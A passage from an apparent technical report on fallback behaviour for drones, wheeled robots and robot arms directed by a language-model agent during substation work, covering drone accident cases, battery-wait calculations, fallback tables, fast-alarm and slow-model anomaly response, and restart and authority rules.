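Stopping can also cause trouble when many machines do it together. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Waymo's driverless taxis stopped and blocked traffic in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic lights and mobile networks. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, but a spike in requests created a backlog that delayed some answers. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety, told Fortune (2025)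 that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. It is sensible for one car to pause and ask, but the company also needed a plan for hundreds of cars asking at once.

### What each device can do

| Device | Fallback | Safe if | Dangerous if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | Hover | It knows its position and has enough charge | The wait outlasts the battery |
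| | Return | The home point is right and the route is clear | Something new stands in the way |
| | Land | The ground below is clear | A person, a busbar or an escape route is below |
| | Cut the motors | Nothing below can be harmed | It falls on someone or across conductors |
| Wheeled robot | Halt | It stands clear of exits | It blocks an escape route |
| | Clear the escape route | Its scanner works and the path is free | It drives towards people who are leaving |
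| Robot arm | Hold | It touches nothing live and traps nobody | A probe stays against a terminal |
| | Retreat | It can reverse along the way it came in | The probe touches two conductors at once |
| | Release | The object cannot fall | A dropped tool lands on conductors |

"Hold" also needs a more precise definition for an arm. If the controller cuts power immediately, a heavy arm can sag unless its brakes stop it. If the motors stay on, the arm keeps its position, but a fault could still move it.

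### Accidents in which a fallback failed

Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) has published several cases in which a drone's fallback depended on information that was missing or wrong. In April 2021, a drone supporting a police search at a quarry took off without a satellite position, so it never recorded its take-off point. The return function could not work, and the drone drifted about 5 km in the wind. In November 2021, a drone over a construction site in Rugby lost its heading reference because of magnetic interference, and the AAIB found that this had prevented it from carrying out the return command. A third drone hit a concrete structure on a building site. The AAIB thought the drone had probably not set its home point correctly, although the pilot's screen showed the point in the right place.

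In other cases the return did not start. The AAIB's *DJI Inspire 2* (2022) describes a drone that lost its link near a tower and, for reasons the investigators could not explain, landed on top of it instead of flying home. In October 2024, a Skydio X10D lost its link on a training flight and did not carry out its programmed return, according to the AAIB. Its operator recovered it about 1,600 m from the launch point. In November 2024, a drone on an automated mapping flight did not respond to the return command. CHIRP, a British aviation safety reporting programme, reproduced the case for other operators.

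A fallback can also start as designed and still injure someone. In December 2022, a drone surveying a housing site in Lancashire detected a rapid loss of battery power and began an automatic landing from a height of 50 m (Prior, 2023, *Drone hits builder during site survey flight*). It became erratic on the way down, stopped responding to its pilot and struck a worker. The AAIB could not determine the cause, but noted that the pilot might have had a chance to notice the unusual battery drain during the control checks and abort the flight.

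A similar loss occurred during inspection work in the North Sea in April 2017. A drone working from a ship was about 30 m out when it appeared to enter its lost-link emergency mode, the AAIB reported. It then went out of control and crashed into the sea, according to Energy Voice. A kill switch can also fail. On a demonstration flight described by Urban Air Mobility News, the switch had no effect and the aircraft climbed to about 8,000 feet.

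Two recent cases ended better. A large fixed-wing drone lost its link when someone unplugged a laptop, which isolated the control unit's backup power supply. The drone circled until its crew set up emergency communications and could fly it home, according to the AAIB (2025). In December 2025, a navigation fault took a test aircraft outside its geofence over Salisbury Plain. The AAIB found that the operator ended the flight only after confirming that the aircraft was over a safe area. The operator has since added the ability to switch to other navigation sources.

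Pilots and conventional autopilots controlled the aircraft in these cases, and the accounts mention no language model. The cases therefore don't show how often a scheduling agent would fail, and none involves a wheeled robot or an arm. But a drone that takes orders from an agent relies on the same return and landing functions when it loses contact with the agent. A plan checker can at least forbid take-off until the drone has a satellite position, a home point and a heading. The home point shown on screen can be wrong, so the drone should also complete a short test return before it flies near conductors.

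### How long a drone can wait for an answer

A drone that asks the control room a question has to leave while it can still get home. It must turn back when its charge falls to

B = r(d/(v − w) + ℓ) + m

where r is the charge it uses per minute, d the distance home, v its speed through the air, w the headwind, ℓ the time it needs to land and m a reserve. The figures here are assumptions. Suppose the drone uses 3% a minute, is 600 m from its landing pad, flies at 5 m/s against a headwind of 2 m/s, needs one minute to land and keeps 20% in reserve. The flight home takes 3.3 minutes, so the drone has to leave at 33%. If it has 45% when it asks, it can wait for (45 − 33)/3 = 4 minutes.

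By the queue calculated earlier for one operator, that is often too short. Each answer takes the operator two minutes on average, in addition to the wait:

| Situation | Time until the answer | Charge needed when the drone asks |
|---|---|---|
| Four robots, average wait | 3.1 min | 42% |
| Seven robots, average wait | 5.2 min | 49% |
| Seven robots ask at once and the drone is last | 14 min | 75% |

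If the headwind rises to 4 m/s during the wait, the drone's ground speed falls to 1 m/s, and the flight and landing use 33% of the charge. A drone that leaves with 33% would land with an empty battery. At that wind speed it should leave with 53%, so the autopilot has to recalculate the limit continually.

The reserve also covers some battery faults. If consumption doubled on the way home, the drone would arrive with 7% charge, but if it tripled, the drone would not arrive. The site therefore needs prepared landing places along the route, with a way to check that nobody is standing on them.

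### A fallback for each step at panel 7

Losing the agent and losing the link call for different responses. People can still send the robots commands if the agent stops responding, but a robot that loses its link has to rely on instructions it stored in advance. The survey *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* (2026) warns that models running in a remote data centre may be unavailable or too slow for remote inspection, and recommends making the fallback part of the dispatch policy.

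A robot also has to distinguish an agent that has failed from one that is still computing. The agent's software can send a short signal every second, and a timer on the robot starts the fallback if several signals fail to arrive. The signal shows only that the software is running, so the site needs a second, longer time limit for the model's answer.

The following table is a proposal for the running example. It assumes that the control room keeps the supply to panel 7 locked off from step 3 onwards, whatever happens to the robots.

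| Step | Agent silent | Link lost | Person enters the bay | Battery low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The drone takes the thermal image | Hover until the turn-back limit, then return | Wait 20 seconds, then return by the stored route | Move to a clear holding point and do not land near the person | Return, or land at the nearest prepared place |
| 2. The wheeled robot fetches the tester | Drive to the next parking place and stop | The same, using its own scanner | Stop, then clear the exit slowly if it is blocking it | Park outside the escape route |
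| 3. The two-armed robot opens the door | Stop, withdraw the hands and keep people out | The same | Freeze and sound an alarm, because the panel may be live | Close the door and leave while it can |
| 4. The two-armed robot measures the voltage | Withdraw the probe and discard the reading | The same | Freeze and sound an alarm, then withdraw once the person has left | Withdraw the probe and do not repeat the test |
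| 5. The two-armed robot closes the earthing switch | Do not start. If the switch is already moving, finish and hold | The same | Stop the arm at once | Do not start without enough charge to finish and withdraw |

The safest response in step 5 depends on the failure. If the agent stops responding when the switch is half closed, the robot should finish the movement, because stopping would leave the panel in an unclear state. The robot must therefore store the whole movement before it begins. If a person comes within reach, the moving arm is the more immediate danger, so the robot should stop it. Stopping is acceptable only because the robot has found the conductors dead and the supply is locked off.

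Two failures can also happen at once. For example, a drone with a nearly empty battery may be unable to move to a holding point because somebody has entered the bay. It has to land soon, and where it lands matters more than which fallback it uses. Besides a table of fallbacks, the engineers should therefore give the robots an order of priority, with people's safety first and finishing the job last.

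### One robot's stop can block another

Fallbacks that are safe on their own can conflict. Suppose the link fails during step 4 while the wheeled robot is still in the bay. The two-armed robot backs out of the panel into the aisle just as the wheeled robot enters the aisle to clear the escape route. Without the link, they cannot coordinate which goes first. The engineers could prevent this by having the two-armed robot withdraw only its arms, so the aisle stays free for the wheeled robot.

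Stanford CIS, a centre for law and technology, saw the same problem during the San Francisco power cut, when some stopped robotaxis blocked others. Freeing them could require moving particular cars first, which is hard for an operator who treats each car as independent.

For factory vehicles, *No Need to Stop the Fleet* (Ogorelysheva, Howar and Chen, 2026) proposes closing off only the area affected by a fault. European standards require an emergency stop on every driverless industrial truck, but a local fault can in practice halt the whole fleet. The control system would instead announce a *dead zone* around the fault, and vehicles whose routes avoid the zone would carry on. In the basic version, the other vehicles drive until they reach the zone and stop inside it. In the second version, those far enough away go round the zone anticlockwise and then rejoin their routes.

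The researchers proved that vehicles on the detour do not collide if all vehicles keep a minimum distance from one another. The proof assumes that the vehicles move on a grid, that their original routes were free of collisions, and that communication delays are negligible. The last assumption fails in a substation that has lost its link, because a robot that cannot receive the announcement has no information about the zone. The basic version would also be a poor choice for a bay with a person or a fire in it, since it sends more machines there.

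At panel 7, the drone has four fallback options, the wheeled robot two and the arm three, which makes 24 combinations, or 120 over the five steps. A program can simulate all 120 and reject those in which two robots meet or every exit is blocked. The check also has to include the control room staff. If they restore the supply at 4 p.m. because the planned work should be over, they may energise a panel with a robot's probe still inside.

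### A fast alarm and a slower choice

A prepared table covers only the failures that somebody listed. A language model could help interpret an unexpected situation, but it is too slow to be the first response. Even the fastest model in *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) took a median of 1.26 seconds to answer, whereas a certified protective stop reacts within milliseconds. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that the time a robot spends on diagnosis can cause the collision it is trying to avoid.

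Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, therefore divided the response between a fast detector and a slow model. Their method works as follows:

1. Before the flight, a small language model turns descriptions of ordinary scenes into embeddings *e*ᵢ and stores them.
2. During the flight, it does the same with the current scene and compares the result *e* with the stored ones. In the simplest version, the anomaly score is s = −max cos(*e*ᵢ, *e*), so a scene scores high if nothing similar is in store.
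3. If the score exceeds that of 95% of the ordinary scenes, the drone starts a manoeuvre that keeps its prepared fallbacks within reach, usually by slowing down. The flight plans for all these fallbacks are identical for the first K time steps.
4. Meanwhile, a larger language model decides whether the anomaly is harmless or which fallback the drone should use.
5. The drone resumes its task or follows the chosen plan.

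Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone reaches the chosen fallback area within a fixed time if the large model answers within K steps. The drone reached the area in all 500 simulated scenarios. A planner that prepared fallbacks but ignored the model's delay succeeded in 23%, and one that started planning only after the alarm succeeded in 15%. These figures show only whether the drone reached the area the model chose, not whether the choice was right. In a separate test on written scenarios, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of the hazardous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones.

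The researchers also flew a real drone that had to land on a red box. If another drone was on the red box, it was to land on a blue one, and if both were occupied, it was to hover in a holding zone. When an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground set off the alarm, the model correctly let the landing continue. These were demonstrations with no reported success rate. The fast detector ran almost 19 times a second on a computer suitable for a drone. The simulation had allowed the large model 1.5 seconds, but on the hardware GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4 took 18.9. At the simulated drone's average speed of 2.5 m/s, a drone would fly about 4 m in 1.5 seconds and 47 m in 18.9 seconds.

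A longer allowance makes it harder to keep every fallback within reach. Sinha and colleagues did not specify what the drone should do when the answer is late, but the table for panel 7 would supply a default. The threshold also needs refining, because by definition about 5% of ordinary scenes exceed it. At ten checks a second, that would trigger an alarm about every two seconds if the scenes were independent, though in practice the alarms would cluster.

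Later work does more of the slow reasoning before an alarm. In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), large models suggest landing places and list possible dangers while the robot works normally, which takes about 4 to 16 seconds per query. After an alarm, the drone's own hardware needs 0.011 seconds to judge whether a place is dangerous and 1.28 seconds to plan a route. In data from a four-legged robot in a room under construction, the best version recognised 82% of the dangerous descriptions, such as a person on a ladder, and 98% of the safe ones. With two other embedding models, the average of these two rates fell from 90% to 73% and 66%. The planned routes do not account for moving obstacles, and a stored landing place goes out of date like any other entry in the site model, so a camera should check it again before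 the drone descends.

Christensen and colleagues adapted the idea to a small unmanned vessel. When an alarm goes off, the model can choose only from short routes that a program has already checked, and the vessel holds its position if the model fails to answer. In 40 harbour scenes, a clear majority of human raters accepted the best model's choice 68% of the time, compared with 45% for always holding position, though the uncertainty ranges overlap because there were so few scenes. The complete sequence also worked in five runs on the water, but the researchers raised the alarm by hand and the model took about 30 seconds to answer.

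An onboard language model can make a drone's landing less safe if its answers are not constrained. In *Onboard Lightweight LLM Reasoning for Human-Aware Safe UAV Navigation* (2026), drones had to land without coming within 1 m of moving people. A conventional planner succeeded in 28% to 34% of trials. Adding a small language model reduced this to between 6% and 12%, because malformed or invented answers disrupted the planner. Giving the same model stored safety information and restricting the form of its answers raised success to between 74% and 96%.

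*HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) describes a household monitor that divides the work more simply. A fast model triggers a hardware stop when a hazard is obvious and passes only doubtful scenes to a slower model. A substation could use the same arrangement, but trigger the action listed for each device in the fallback table instead of a hardware stop.

### Restarting after a failure

Suppose the link fails just after the agent has told the robot to close the earthing switch. The robot may not have received the command, or the switch may be closed or stuck halfway. According to *Agent libOS* (2026), software for running language-model agents, a timeout or a crashed program is never evidence that a command was not carried out. Repeating the command is also risky. If the skill is "toggle switch", a second call opens a switch that the first one closed. "Close switch" is better because repeating it does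 no harm once the switch is closed.

Restoring the agent from a saved copy doesn't restore the panel. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) notes that a saved state may not be fit to continue from. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) contrasts software agents, which can often go back to a snapshot, with robots, which have to plan from a world they have already changed. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) explains that a robot can continue from the changed scene or first return it to a known condition. For panel 7, a known condition means that the supply is locked off, the arms are withdrawn and nobody is in the bay.

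An accident without any agent shows why the old plan is dangerous. A pilot at a building site in Kent reused a pre-programmed flight, and the drone hit a tower crane that had gone up since the last one, according to Prior, in *Survey drone hits crane on construction site*. At panel 7, the sequence for a restart could be:

1. The authorised person who issues permits keeps the supply locked off and finds out why the agent or link failed.
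2. Instruments and robots report switch positions, charge, locations and what each gripper is holding. Somebody inspects anything that no working sensor covers.
3. The software marks all other facts about the job as unknown and cancels the old voltage reading, the old plan and its permission.
4. The authorised person declares the bay safe for robots to resume work.
5. The agent writes a new plan from the confirmed state, and the plan goes through the same checks and approvals as the first.

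*The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) describes software that restricts when digital agents can run recovery plans. Each approved plan has an identifier that works only once. Before the plan runs, the software compares the current state with the state at approval and rejects the plan if they differ. It checks again before every step. At a substation, these checks work only for conditions that an instrument can report.

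Rules for ending a fallback are less developed than rules for starting one. *Automated vehicles* (2026) finds that regulations require a driverless car to reach a low-risk condition when it cannot continue, but give no details on how it should leave that condition. A remote operator must work out why the car stopped, mostly from the car's own sensors, which are a poor basis for a decision if one of them caused the stop. Ogorelysheva and colleagues also leave the return of isolated vehicles to future work.

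Some interruptions don't require the full procedure. For example, a new program could take over DroneServer's interrupted survey because the server had kept the record and taking photographs had changed nothing on the ground.

### Who may start and end a fallback

Engineers who rely on limits enforced below the model want the safety layer to start a fallback without waiting for approval. F3269 also lets that layer return control automatically once the aircraft is back inside the threshold. Automatic return is reasonable when a gust has pushed a drone towards a fence, but it would be dangerous after a person has walked up to the earthing switch, because they may still be behind the open door.

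Supporters of plan checking would treat the fallback as another plan and check it in advance together with the other robots' fallbacks. They would resume the job when a new plan passes. Supporters of more capable models would let the model choose the fallback and dismiss false alarms, as Sinha and colleagues do. This avoids many needless interruptions, but GPT-4 dismissed 11% of the hazardous anomalies in their test. A newer model may do better, but a site would have to measure that on its own alarms.

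Under human authority, a person can start a fallback at any time and decides when it ends. The International Maritime Organization's draft code for autonomous ships, which Christensen and colleagues followed, requires immediate human override and a predefined fallback that notifies the operator. But nobody can override a robot that has lost its link, so this approach also needs an automatic trigger. Certification engineers would assign that trigger to a safety function and require a deliberate reset followed by a separate start command, so that releasing a stop button never sets a robot arm in motion.

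A site can let the agent, any worker and the safety layer start a prepared fallback, since a mistaken start usually just delays work. It can restrict who ends the fallback, because ending it by mistake can put a person next to a moving arm or a live conductor. Mistaken starts can also be dangerous, because a drone could hit somebody each time it lands unnecessarily. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* recommends reporting how often each fallback occurs. The autopilot can end the drone's geofence correction itself, but the authorised person should end the fallback for the two-armed robot at panel 7, after looking behind the door.
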